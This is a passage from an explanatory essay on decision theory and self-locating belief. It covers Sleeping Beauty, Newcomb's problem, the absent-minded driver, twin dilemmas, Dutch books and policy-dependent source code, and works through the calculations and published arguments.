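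Bets also seem to favour thirding. Suppose that at each awakening Beauty may accept a bet that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. A thirder expects to gain 33 cents and accepts, while a halfer expects to lose 50 cents and declines. Accepting is the better plan because Beauty wins twice on tails, for an average gain of 50 cents per experiment. But a halfer can reply that her supposition is at fault, not her credence. If she supposed that she would accept at both awakenings, she would count the $2 twice and take the bet.

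With the 75% predictor, a halfer assigns probability 1/2 to heads and therefore 1/4 to being the simulation. A thirder assigns 1/3 to each of the agent's three possible positions: at the boxes after heads, at the boxes after tails, and in the simulation. One-boxing is better by $249,250 for the halfer and by $332,667 for the thirder, so both one-box.

They can disagree if the clear box holds more. Put $400,000 in it. An agent with a policy of one-boxing can expect $750,000, and one with a policy of two-boxing can expect $650,000. A causal agent calculates the advantage of one-boxing as follows:

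- Thirder: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 = $66,667
- Halfer: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000

The halfer takes both boxes and does worse on average. Her choice also depends on how the predictor reaches 75% accuracy. Suppose the predictor always runs a simulation, then acts on the result 75% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Every policy has the same expected payoff as before, but halfers and thirders now both assign probability 1/2 to being the simulation. One-boxing in the simulation raises the chance of a full box by 50 percentage points, so one-boxing is better by $50,000 overall, and the halfer one-boxes. The thirder one-boxes in both cases.

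### The absent-minded driver

Economists had already found a similar problem that involves no predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he must take the second exit off the highway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

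If he can't randomise, he can only plan to exit, which gets him 0, or to continue, which gets him 1, so he plans to continue. But when he reaches an exit with this plan, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving the highway now seems to be worth 2. He wants to change his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit.

He can do better by randomising. Let *p* be the probability that he continues at any exit he reaches. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice:

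EU(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is greatest when *p* is 2/3, which makes the trip worth 4/3. Whether he will want to follow this plan on the road depends on where he thinks he is. Piccione and Rubinstein propose that his credence should match the long-run proportion of his decisions that he would make at each place. Philosophers now call this rule Generalised Thirding. If E[#(*s*)] is the expected number of times the agent is in position *s*, the rule is:

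P(*s*) = E[#(*s*)] / Σ E[#(*s*′)]

The sum runs over all the positions the agent might be in. On an average trip, the driver reaches the first exit once and the second exit 2/3 of a time, so he is 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5, confident that he is at the first. Now he supposes a different act at this exit only, and assumes that he will follow the plan if he reaches another:

- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
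- Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Both acts have a value of 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan, and the plan is ratifiable. This value is higher than the 4/3 he expected in the bar because his credences give double weight to trips in which he passes the first exit, and only those trips have a payoff above zero.

The result depends on both his credence and his supposition. If he supposes that the probability he chooses now will apply at both exits, but keeps the credence of 3/5, he will want to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. The only plan he would then be content to follow is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. Alternatively, he could reason like a halfer and divide the probability of each possible trip equally among the exits he reaches on it. He would then be 2/3 confident that he is at the first exit. Continuing would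 be worth 5/3 to him and exiting 4/3, so he would again abandon the best plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein found both suppositions intuitive and had no firm view about which was right. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver considers different things in the bar and on the road, but that this involves no paradox or inconsistency.

### Why the best policy is ratifiable

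A policy is ex ante optimal if it is best as judged before the agent enters the problem. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the driver's case is an instance of a general rule: every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a causal agent that uses Generalised Thirding. The driver's problem also helps explain why. If he plans to continue with probability *p*, the causal advantage of continuing over exiting is:

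(4 − 6*p*) / (1 + *p*)

The top line is the slope of EU(*p*), the rate at which the plan improves as *p* increases. The bottom line is the expected number of exits he reaches. An agent that slightly raises the probability of an act raises it everywhere it follows the policy. For a small enough change, the total effect is the sum of the effects at each position, weighted by how often the agent is there. Generalised Thirding weights the effects in the same proportions. So if some act looked causally better than following the policy, a small shift towards that act would improve the policy, which means the policy was not optimal.

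This is the best argument for combining thirding with causal supposition. A causal agent credits itself only with what one instance does, and thirding makes up for this by counting every instance. Halfers can reach the optimal policy by using evidential supposition instead. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) pairs it with a form of halfing, so that the agent counts each possible course of events once but supposes that every instance in the same situation acts alike. Ex ante optimal policies are stable for this agent too. One therefore can't choose between halfing and thirding by asking which leads to good decisions unless one has already decided how to suppose an act.

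In 2016 Jessica Taylor proved a version of the theorem for agents that repeatedly observe something and act, without remembering earlier steps. Newcomb's problem fits this description if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Taylor considered a form of UDT that chooses the policy with the highest ex ante expected utility, and showed that a causal agent with a thirder's credences would be content to follow any policy that UDT selects. So in these problems an agent can endorse UDT's policy without supposing that a fixed algorithm has a different output.

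A policy can be ratifiable without being optimal, so the converse of the theorem is false. Tewolde and colleagues show that the ratifiable policies are exactly those that satisfy a standard condition for a maximum, which is roughly that no small change in the policy has a payoff that slopes upward. Lower peaks satisfy this condition, and the bottom of a valley can too. Finding the best policy can be extremely hard for a computer, but methods that repeatedly take small uphill steps can find a ratifiable one. Tewolde and colleagues have artificial agents partly in mind, including an agent that someone simulates to check that it will be trustworthy in the real world. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several players and prove that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of this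 kind.

### Twins who are not exact copies

These theorems apply when everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues consider predictors and twins that are only similar to the agent. They describe the similarity with a dependence function, which maps the agent's policy to the policy of the predictor or twin. For an exact copy, the function returns the agent's policy unchanged. For the 75% predictor, it gives the probability of filling the box as 25% plus half the agent's probability of one-boxing.

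Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins called Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora faces the choice twice, and a drug makes her forget the first occasion. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are:

| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

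Dorothea believes that Theodora reasons much as she does but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability:

*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

Theodora therefore cooperates one time in six if Dorothea always defects, half the time if Dorothea tosses a fair coin, and five times in six if Dorothea always cooperates.

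Dorothea can treat this as a problem about copies. She imagines that on each occasion Theodora runs three simulations of her, and then has a 5/6 chance of doing what most of them do and a 1/6 chance of doing the opposite. This gives exactly the function *F*. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under Generalised Thirding she is 6/7 confident that she is in a simulation.

If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her act matters only when the other two simulations on that occasion disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Cooperating then raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on that occasion from 1/6 to 5/6. This is worth 3 to Dorothea, but only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, which has probability *F*(*p*). Multiplying these together, the causal advantage of cooperating is:

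6/7 × 4*p*(1 − *p*)*F*(*p*) − 1/7 × 2

If Dorothea expects always to defect, the simulations never disagree, so cooperating has no benefit and defecting is ratifiable. Always cooperating isn't ratifiable, for the same reason. A policy that mixes the two acts is ratifiable only if the advantage is zero, which happens when *p* is about 0.36 or 0.88.

| Probability of cooperating | Ex ante expected utility | Ratifiable? |
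|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy is ratifiable, as the theorem requires, but the worst policy is too. If Dorothea expects to cooperate 36% of the time, she has no causal reason to do anything else, although any other policy would be better for her.

The simulations are part of Dorothea's model, and she needn't believe that Theodora literally runs them. Models with more simulations would give her different credences, but Cooper and colleagues prove that the ratifiable policies would be the same.

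Some dependence functions can't come from any fixed number of simulations. Suppose that a twin cooperates with probability 4*p*(1 − *p*). She certainly cooperates if the agent tosses a fair coin, and certainly defects if the agent always defects. If she relied on simulations, an agent that tosses a coin might happen to defect in all of them. She couldn't then distinguish it from an agent that always defects, so she would have to defect, but she is supposed to cooperate for certain with an agent that tosses a coin.

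Cooper and colleagues offer two ways around this. The twin can run more and more simulations and apply the dependence function to the share that cooperate. If the function is continuous, the imitation becomes arbitrarily accurate, and some sequence of ratifiable policies approaches the optimal ones. Because ratifiability depends only on small changes, the agent can instead use a model that is accurate only near the policy it expects to follow, provided that the dependence function has a well-defined slope there.

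### Weights in place of simulations

Cooper and colleagues' most general method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, does without simulations. Suppose the agent shifts its policy π a small distance ε towards always performing act *a*. The agent describes the twin's response with two quantities, a weight ρ and a "transformation" τ(*a*), which is itself a policy for the twin:

*F*(π + ε(*a* − π)) ≈ *F*(π) + ερ(τ(*a*) − *F*(π))

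As the agent's policy moves towards *a*, the twin's policy moves towards τ(*a*) at ρ times the rate. The agent then reasons as if it might be the twin. Its credence in each position is proportional to the expected number of times the position occurs, multiplied by the weight of whoever acts there. If it is in the twin's position, it supposes that performing *a* makes the twin follow τ(*a*). In Dorothea's problem, weights of 1 for herself and 3 for Theodora give the same 6/7 as the simulations.

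Their main theorem is that if the dependence functions have well-defined slopes everywhere, a policy is ratifiable under these beliefs exactly when no small shift towards any act increases ex ante expected utility to first order. Every ex ante optimal policy is therefore ratifiable. If a twin's behaviour can instead jump as the agent's policy changes, no reasonable self-locating beliefs always make the optimal policy ratifiable.

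"Ex ante" has an evidential meaning in this theorem. The agent evaluates a policy by what it should expect given that it has the policy, whether or not adopting it would cause anything. For example, if a predictor relied on the agent's genes, a commitment made after birth couldn't affect the prediction, so a causal theorist planning ahead would still two-box, but one-boxing is the optimal policy under Cooper and colleagues' definition. Their agent chooses its acts causally, but the description of its problem already contains the evidential connection.

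A second version of the twins' story shows the method at work. Dorothea takes a medicine that makes her choose at random 20% of the time, so if she means to cooperate with probability *p*, she does so with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on each occasion with the square root of that probability. No fixed number of simulations gives a square root, but the slope exists everywhere, so Dorothea can use a weight of 0.8 for herself and 2 for Theodora. Since Theodora acts twice, Dorothea is 0.8/4.8, or 1/6, confident that she is herself and 5/6 confident that she is Theodora. In Theodora's position, cooperating raises the probability that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2. The advantage of cooperating is:

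5/6 × 3 × 0.2 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6

This is positive whatever *p* is, so Dorothea always intends to cooperate, which is also the ex ante optimal policy. But the 5/6 doesn't measure where she is likely to be. A weight of 3 for Theodora would have made it 15/17 and led to the same choice.

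## What does the appeal to self-location cost?

A causal decision theorist who thinks it might be the prediction can one-box without supposing that a fixed computation returns something else, but it has to defend this belief about where it is. Some critics say that the agent has good evidence against the belief, and others that the belief gives a selfish agent no reason to one-box. The method is also open to question, because Cooper and colleagues look for beliefs under which causal reasoning leads to good policies, and people don't usually decide what to believe that way.

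### Knowing that one is not the prediction

Many predictors don't simulate anyone. One might study the agent's genes, and another might watch how similar people choose. Neither method creates a copy of the agent that faces the two boxes, so the agent seems to have no reason to think it might be such a copy. Even a predictor who runs a simulation may run one that isn't conscious. An agent that knows the simulation isn't conscious can infer from its own consciousness that it is at the real boxes, where a causal agent takes both.

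The usual reply is that this reasoning won't fool an accurate predictor. Suppose the agent takes both boxes because it notices that it is conscious. If the simulation has no matching step, it may take one box, and the prediction will be wrong. An accurate simulation must therefore register "I am conscious" and take both boxes because of it. The same goes for anything else that affects the choice. Carlsmith imagines a simulation that finds a sign on the wall saying that it is a simulation. It could then take one box, leading the predictor to fill that box, while the real agent sees a different sign and takes both. An accurate predictor has to keep such signs out of the simulation.

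This shows that the agent can't profit from the difference between itself and the simulation, but the agent could still be aware of the difference. An unconscious program that prints "I am conscious" gives a conscious person no reason to doubt that she is conscious. For the agent to be really uncertain which one it is, we need Cooper and colleagues' bolder idea that anything that behaves or functions like the agent is a possible self. Functionalists about the mind may already accept this for a detailed simulation, but it is hard to accept for a psychologist's notes.

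Much simpler evidence causes the same problem. Cooper and colleagues mention a twin prisoner's dilemma in which the twins wear shoes of different colours. An agent who sees that her shoes are red knows which twin she is. If she considers only positions that match what she sees, causal reasoning leads her to defect, although the shoes have nothing to do with how the twins reason. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow an agent to give credence to positions where the observations differ from its own. Their agent can see her red shoes and still reason as if she might be the twin in blue ones. She may then cooperate, but her credence that she is the other twin no longer reflects any real uncertainty about which twin she is.

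### A selfish simulation

If the agent is the simulation, it won't be around to spend the money. Aaronson and Neal deal with this by giving both instances a shared goal, such as enriching the real person or a charity. Carlsmith asks what happens without one. Suppose the predictor shuts down the simulation as soon as it has chosen, and each instance cares only about itself. An agent that thinks it equally likely to be either, and is 99% sure that both will two-box, values its options like this:

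EU(one box) = 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000

EU(two boxes) = 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $11,000 = $5,500

Two-boxing is better by $500 whatever the agent expects to do.

Carlsmith has two replies to anyone who insists that the simulation ought to care about the original: decision theorists generally take an agent's preferences as given, and caring about oneself but not one's copies is at least consistent. Identical agents also don't automatically want the same thing. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists in different places who both believe "my country right or wrong". Similarly, two copies who each want the money "for me" disagree about who should have it.

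The claim seems better limited to causal agents whose goal stays the same whichever instance they turn out to be, such as a program built to earn money for a company. Self-location gives these agents a reason to one-box. This excludes the usual twin prisoner's dilemma, where each twin wants money for herself. A selfish causal agent who doesn't know which twin she is still expects $1,000 more from defecting, because defecting pays $1,000 more in either room. EDT and FDT recommend cooperating even when the twins are selfish.

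Cooper and colleagues' Dorothea cares only about her own prison sentence, but her best policy is to cooperate most of the time. This is possible because the method counts only Dorothea's payoffs, even when she considers being in Theodora's position. Counting only Dorothea's payoffs makes sense for a simulated Dorothea who is loyal to the original, but not for someone who thinks she may really be Theodora, because Theodora has her own sentence to worry about.

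### Carlsmith's wider objection

Carlsmith concludes that uncertainty about who one is can't save CDT in general. He imagines twins who know who they are. One wears a blue hat and the other a red one, or the authorities changed one twin's values during copying, so that one wants to create utopias and the other paperclips. Carlsmith thinks the twins should cooperate if their choices are still closely correlated and mutual cooperation is valuable enough, and uncertainty about identity can't be the reason, because neither twin has any.

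Cooper and colleagues' weights answer part of this, because they do not depend on what the twin wants. A causal agent with suitable weights could be content to cooperate even with the paperclip maker. But it would have to act on a credence that it is the paperclip maker while knowing from its own desires that it isn't. Carlsmith seems right that uncertainty does not produce cooperation in such a case.

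Carlsmith also reports that the rehearsals with play money persuade him to one-box, and that doubts about being in a simulation play no part. This is weaker evidence, since an argument can justify a choice even if something else first made it attractive. He notes that the rehearsals are most convincing if the predictor can follow every whim, even those of someone who spins around with her eyes closed and presses the first button she sees. A predictor would probably need a very detailed model to do that, so the case for one-boxing feels strongest where a simulation is most plausible.

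### Where the theorems stop

An agent that accepts these beliefs may still choose badly, as Dorothea does if she settles on the worst of her ratifiable policies. One could tell her to follow the ratifiable policy with the highest ex ante expected utility, but that comparison would identify the best policy without using her beliefs about where she is.

The beliefs are also partly arbitrary. In the version with the medicine, Theodora's weight can rise from 2 to 3 without changing Dorothea's choice, because the effect of cooperating in Theodora's position shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.13 as the credence grows. The permissible weight has a minimum but no maximum, so Dorothea could be arbitrarily close to certain that she is Theodora.

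Cooper and colleagues also assume that instances with the same policy randomise independently. They use a game to show why. An agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in the box that the simulation did not take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. An agent that can toss its own coin does best by picking a box at random, since it then differs from the simulation half the time and gains 50 cents on average. If both instances must get the same result from any coin they use, the simulation always picked the same box as the agent, so the agent loses $1 by taking a box and the best policy is to take neither.

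A causal agent will prefer to deviate from that policy. If it expects to take neither box, it thinks each is 50% likely to hold $3, so buying one seems to be worth 50 cents. If it is the simulation, its choice doesn't matter, because it expects the real agent to take neither. Any credence in being the real agent therefore makes buying a box look better. This limitation is awkward because two copies of a deterministic program with identical inputs can't randomise independently, and such copies were already the hardest case for CDT. Such causal agents may still do well in particular problems, such as Newcomb's, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

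The last limit concerns predictors whose response jumps. Cooper and colleagues define two properties that a theory of self-locating belief may have:

- A theory is *faithful* if, whenever a problem contains an exact copy of the agent that has some chance of existing, the agent gives some credence to being that copy. The agent must also think that performing an act in the copy's position makes the copy more likely to perform that act than any alternative would.
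- A theory is *fanciful* if it sometimes gives credence to being in a position that has no chance of occurring under the agent's policy.

Generalised Thirding and its extension are faithful and not fanciful. Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory with both properties always makes the best policy ratifiable if dependence functions can be discontinuous.

Their proof uses a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned it if there was any positive probability that the agent would drink. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, abstaining is worth 0 and drinking poison is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. Suppose the agent expects to follow it:

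1. The predictor did not poison the wine, so facing a poisoned bottle has no chance of occurring. A theory that isn't fanciful gives that position no credence.
2. If the agent is in the predictor's position, nothing it does matters, because nobody will drink the wine.
3. A faithful theory gives some credence to being at the real bottle, which holds good wine. Drinking there is worth 1 more than abstaining.

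The agent therefore wants to drink, and abstaining is not ratifiable. An FDT agent avoids this problem because it supposes that, if it drank, the predictor would have foreseen it.

A predictor who only samples the agent's behaviour could not detect a very small chance of drinking, but one who reads source code might. Allowing fanciful beliefs doesn't solve the problem either. Cooper and colleagues describe a series of problems in which the dependence moves in steps, which become so small that it is almost exact copying. Any theory that made the best policy ratifiable in all of these problems would also make every policy that mixes the two acts ratifiable, so it would give the agent almost no guidance.

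### Which beliefs go with which decision theory

A causal agent needs to be a thirder to be sure that the best policy is ratifiable, but thirding can lose an evidential agent money. R. A. Briggs showed this with a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets offered at different times, each of which the agent finds attractive but which together guarantee a loss. The stakes below come from DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), with the small bonus that makes each bet attractive set at $1. Sleeping Beauty gets the first offer on Sunday and the second at every awakening, which means twice if the coin lands tails.

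| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet at each awakening | −$19 | +$6 |
| Total if she takes every bet | −$2 | −$2 |

On Sunday everyone agrees that heads has a probability of one half, so the first bet is worth $1.50. When Beauty wakes, an evidential thirder is 2/3 confident of tails. She also reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at both awakenings, and wins $12:

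1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12 = $1.67

She accepts and loses $2 however the coin landed.

A different pair of bets catches causal halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can win $16 on tails or lose $14 on heads. At each awakening, she can win $11 on heads or lose $9 on tails. If she takes every bet, she loses $3 on heads and $2 on tails. Four kinds of agent value the bets offered at an awakening as follows:

| | −$19 on heads, +$6 on tails | +$11 on heads, −$9 on tails |
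|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | −$2.33 | −$2.33 |
| Evidential halfer | −$3.50 | −$3.50 |
| Evidential thirder | +$1.67 | −$8.33 |
| Causal halfer | −$6.50 | +$1.00 |

In both cases, a plan to accept at every awakening loses $3.50 on average. An evidential halfer calculates this figure. A causal thirder gets this figure divided by 1.5, the expected number of awakenings, so she makes the same choice. Tails deserves extra weight because it brings two bets. The causal thirder adds that weight through her credence and the evidential halfer through her supposition. The evidential thirder adds it twice, and the causal halfer doesn't add it at all. Armstrong concludes that one can't work out either an agent's beliefs or its decision theory from its choices alone.

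Double counting can also occur without amnesia. Paul Christiano, whom DiGiovanni quotes, imagines checking a mathematical claim that seems 50% likely with a calculator that is right 99% of the time. Suppose many copies of an agent do this on separate calculators, and each copy cares about their total winnings. A copy whose calculator confirms the claim should think the odds are 99 to 1 that it is true. But 99 times as many copies will see this result if the claim is true as if it is false, and an agent following EDT counts all their bets. It would therefore bet on the claim at odds of up to 9,801 to 1.

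The same mistake can occur in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the 75% predictor, who tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent, puts $600,000 in the clear box. A policy of two-boxing is then worth $850,000 and one of one-boxing $750,000. An evidential thirder is 2/3 confident that the predictor ran a simulation, and counts the simulation's act along with its own. It values one-boxing at $833,333 and two-boxing at $766,667, so it one-boxes and does worse on average than a causal thirder, which takes both boxes.

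Halfing doesn't always protect an evidential agent from a Dutch book. Vincent Conitzer found one that works against evidential decision theorists whether they are halfers or thirders. It assumes that an act can be evidence about what the agent does on occasions when its information is different but symmetrical. To illustrate, suppose a second coin decides whether Beauty's room contains red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. She wakes and sees red. Halfers usually revise their beliefs by ruling out worlds in which nobody makes their observation. That removes half of the heads cases, where she sees only one colour, and none of the tails cases, where she sees both, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3.

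If she is offered Briggs's bets, and accepting when she sees red is evidence that she also accepts when she sees blue, she counts the $6 twice and values the second bet at $1.67, as the evidential thirder did. She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice is evidence about the other occasion. But then she would have trouble explaining why she should cooperate with a twin in a room of a different colour.

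Philosophers disagree about what such losses prove. *Bayesian Beauty*, by Milano, argues that thirding is consistent with the standard principles of rational belief and not vulnerable to diachronic Dutch books. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* reports that Joseph Halpern constructed such a Dutch book against thirders, and argues that a halfer vulnerable to a Dutch book need not be irrational. Part of the disagreement may come from not stating the decision theory, since the same credence leads to a sure loss under one theory but not another.

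### Should beliefs depend on one's decision theory?

DiGiovanni defends the evidential thirder. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will see that taking every bet loses $2 and commit to taking only the first, so nobody can exploit her. If she can't commit, she has already made the Sunday bet when she wakes. She thinks tails is twice as likely as heads and knows that her choice settles what she does on both days, so she considers the second bet a good one. The combined loss matters only to someone who still has both decisions to make.

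DiGiovanni argues more generally that beliefs are about what the world is like and should not change to suit a view about how to act. If they did, someone unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct would have to be unsure whether to be a halfer or a thirder for that reason alone. DiGiovanni calls this approach "bizarrely ad hoc".

It would also make beliefs depend on preferences. In an example that DiGiovanni adapts from Carlsmith, ten people sit in separate cubicles and a fair coin is tossed. On heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and on tails they all do. Everyone with a red jacket may take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A selfish evidential halfer who sees that she has a red jacket values the bet at 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1, or $2. Before the jackets were handed out, she would have valued a plan to accept the bet if she got one at 0.05 × $5 − 0.5 × $1, or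 −$0.25. A thirder with a red jacket gives heads a credence of 1/11, values the bet at about −$0.45 and declines. So halfing gives an evidential agent the right answer about Briggs's bets, where she counts the winnings from both awakenings, but the wrong answer here, where she ignores other people's winnings. If she chose her beliefs by their results, she would have to change her credence in heads whenever she became more or less selfish.

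A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay agrees that adjusting beliefs in this way is ad hoc, but takes the ad hocness as a sign that something in the combination is wrong, not as a point in favour of evidential thirding. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether to give up EDT or thirding.

The criticism also applies to Cooper and colleagues, though not equally to all their results. For exact copies, some arguments for thirding don't depend on bets. Neal's prince is one. In another, from Ackermans (2024), *Sleeping Beauty*, Beauty has a lucid dream on each day and reaches thirding by ordinary conditioning, indifference between similar possibilities and the known chances of the coin. A causal agent who accepts such an argument has a reason for thirding apart from the good policies it leads to. The weights for twins who are only similar have no comparable support. The main reason to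 give Theodora a weight of 2 is that it makes the best policy ratifiable.

### Doing without self-locating credences

*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) defends the view that no self-locating credence is better than any other in "pure" cases, where all the positions an agent might occupy belong to the same possible world. Someone who wakes without a clock is not in a pure case, since she is unsure when she woke. She can use facts about sleep to judge which times are more likely. But if she knows that she has a perfect duplicate, there is nothing for her credence about which of the two she is to reflect, because no physical process determined which one she would be.

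Bets don't settle the matter either. Adlam imagines that scientists make five copies of a person, assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, and feed each in proportion to her number while she is in a coma. When they wake, each must bet on her own number. They are subjectively identical, so they will all bet the same way. If they want the greatest total winnings, they should bet on 1, because two of them will be right. If they care more about larger copies, they should bet on 10. Whom they care about determines which credences they should use, and no experiment could correct those credences. Adlam concludes that, in betting, these credences only express how much the agent cares about each copy. She also denies that reason requires equal credence in subjectively identical positions.

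If Adlam is right, the self-locating argument for one-boxing is optional. When the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, the simulation and the original exist in the same world, so the agent's uncertainty about which one it is is purely self-locating. A causal agent that gives no credence to being the simulation makes no mistake in its beliefs and takes both boxes.

Armstrong proposes to do without these credences altogether. Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. Armstrong asks what price she would want all her awakenings to accept, using only the coin's ordinary probability of one half. If she cares about total winnings, a price of *x* is worth:

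½ × 2(1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*

She should pay up to £2/3, like a thirder. If she cares about the average winnings of her awakenings, the value is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, and she should pay up to £1/2, like a halfer.

A selfish agent may pay up to £1/2 or £2/3 for a ticket that pays £1 on tails, depending on whom she counts as herself. In one version of the problem, heads creates either Sleeping Beauty or an otherwise identical Snow White, with equal probability, and tails creates both. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she ignores the heads case in which only Snow White exists. Buying the ticket for £*x* then has an expected value to her of ¼ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*), so she pays up to £2/3. If she counts whoever exists on heads as herself because they have the same psychology, she pays up to £1/2. Armstrong therefore thinks that Dutch book arguments for thirding rely on unstated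 assumptions about how much the copies value one another.

Armstrong introduces "linkings" for agents that aren't identical. A linking is a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, and it is self-confirming if it comes true when both agents believe it. For example, if two copies both believe they will choose alike, they will, so that linking is self-confirming. If both believe they will choose differently, they will still reason the same way and choose alike, so that linking is not. An agent following Armstrong's anthropic decision theory adopts self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same, and maximises expected utility given those linkings.

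Suppose an agent has an independent 50% chance, at each of two awakenings, of finding the coupon pretty and valuing it at 5 pence more. The agent can still rely on making the same decision both times if the price is below £2/3 or more than 5 pence above it. Armstrong leaves open how agents with different interests should divide the gains from cooperating. He presents the theory as a practical way to obtain those gains, not as the ideal decision theory.

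Anthropic decision theory avoids every dispute about halfing and thirding, but it gives up the main advantage of the self-locating account. An agent that thinks it may be either of two copies supposes that one of them acts differently, whereas Armstrong's agent supposes that all the linked agents do. If those agents are copies of a deterministic program that declines the coupon, Armstrong's agent has to suppose that the program buys it. Updateless and functional decision theory have the same problem, and Armstrong describes his theory as the anthropic version of both.

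## Can an agent suppose that it is running a different program?

If Armstrong's agent runs a program that declines the coupon, the agent still has to suppose that this program buys the coupon. In 2020, Jessica Taylor proposed a way to avoid such suppositions, called policy-dependent source code. Under this proposal, an agent that had acted otherwise would have been running a different program.

The robot described earlier reads its source code, "A", takes action X, and later wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. It can't consistently imagine that A returned Y. Taylor answers that a robot that took Y would have had different code, perhaps "B", and would have read "B" when it looked. In that world B returns Y, and A would still return X if anyone ran it, so no mathematical fact changes. On this view, the mistake was to suppose that the robot would have read "A" and then taken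 Y.

This resembles Kocurek's suggestion that an agent can suppose that the function it computes, whichever that is, gives a different output. That suggestion doesn't help an agent that stays certain of its function whatever output it supposes. Taylor's robot is certain that it runs A, but gives up that certainty when it supposes that it took Y. People do the same when they suppose that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, however sure they are that he did.

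### Reading the code before acting

We usually assume that what an agent has seen by a certain time depends only on its earlier actions. Taylor drops this assumption. The robot reads its code before it acts, but what it reads depends on what it would go on to do.

Which program the robot would be running depends on its whole policy, because a program determines how the robot would respond to every observation. Suppose the robot considers the policy "take Y on reading 'A', and take X on reading 'B'". A robot with this policy isn't running A, because A takes X on reading "A". If it is running B, it reads "B" and takes X. So the robot supposed that it would take Y on reading "A", but in the resulting world it takes X. To find out what would happen under a policy, the robot has to work out which program would implement the policy and what a robot with that program would read.

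All this assumes that the robot reads its code correctly. If a fault could display "A" to a robot running B, the robot could read "A" and take Y without contradiction, because it would be wrong about its code.

A robot with different code also needs a different history, since someone must have written B instead of A. Abram Demski objects that this only moves the difficulty to an earlier point, because the new code may not fit how the programmers wrote it. Taylor replies that the differences can go back to something like a random event, the laws of nature or the initial conditions of the universe. If they go back to the initial conditions, the proposal is a form of backtracking, with the same strengths and weaknesses. A robot in Suzie's position would lower its hand and win $1, but if offered Gallow's bet on how the universe began, it would give up $10 for $1.

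Taylor's proposal helps with the five-and-ten problem, in which a proof that the agent takes the $5 makes every claim about what follows from taking the $10 true. Taylor's agent might prove that A takes the $5, but it believes that it would not be running A if it took the $10. The proof therefore implies nothing about what would happen if the agent took the $10, and Taylor thinks the agent doesn't need the chicken rule. An observer who knows that the robot took the $5 can also say that the robot would have been better off with a program that took the $10, which she had no useful way to say under counterfactual nonrealism.

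### FDT′ and the predictor's model

Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered and rejected a similar idea, which they call FDT′. An FDT′ agent asks, "What if I made my decisions using a different decision function?" It works out how much utility it would get by using each function in a set instead of its own, then acts as the best of them would. Its own function, *d*, carries out this search and is not in the set.

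This causes trouble in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has modelled *d*. If the agent imagines using other functions while the prediction stays the same, a function that two-boxes always earns $1,000 more than one that one-boxes. The agent therefore two-boxes. The predictor foresees this, because it is what *d* does, and the agent will probably get only $1,000. To avoid this, the agent has to suppose that everyone who models *d* makes predictions as if *d* behaved like the function it is considering. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the agent then faces its original problem of working out what would follow if *d* behaved differently.

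Taylor's proposal avoids this objection if the prediction depends on the robot's code. Suppose the predictor scanned the robot and found A. If the robot had been running B, she would have found B instead. She would then have no model of A, so we don't have to imagine A behaving differently. Taylor's proposal changes the program before the scan, whereas FDT′ swaps the function after the predictor has made her prediction.

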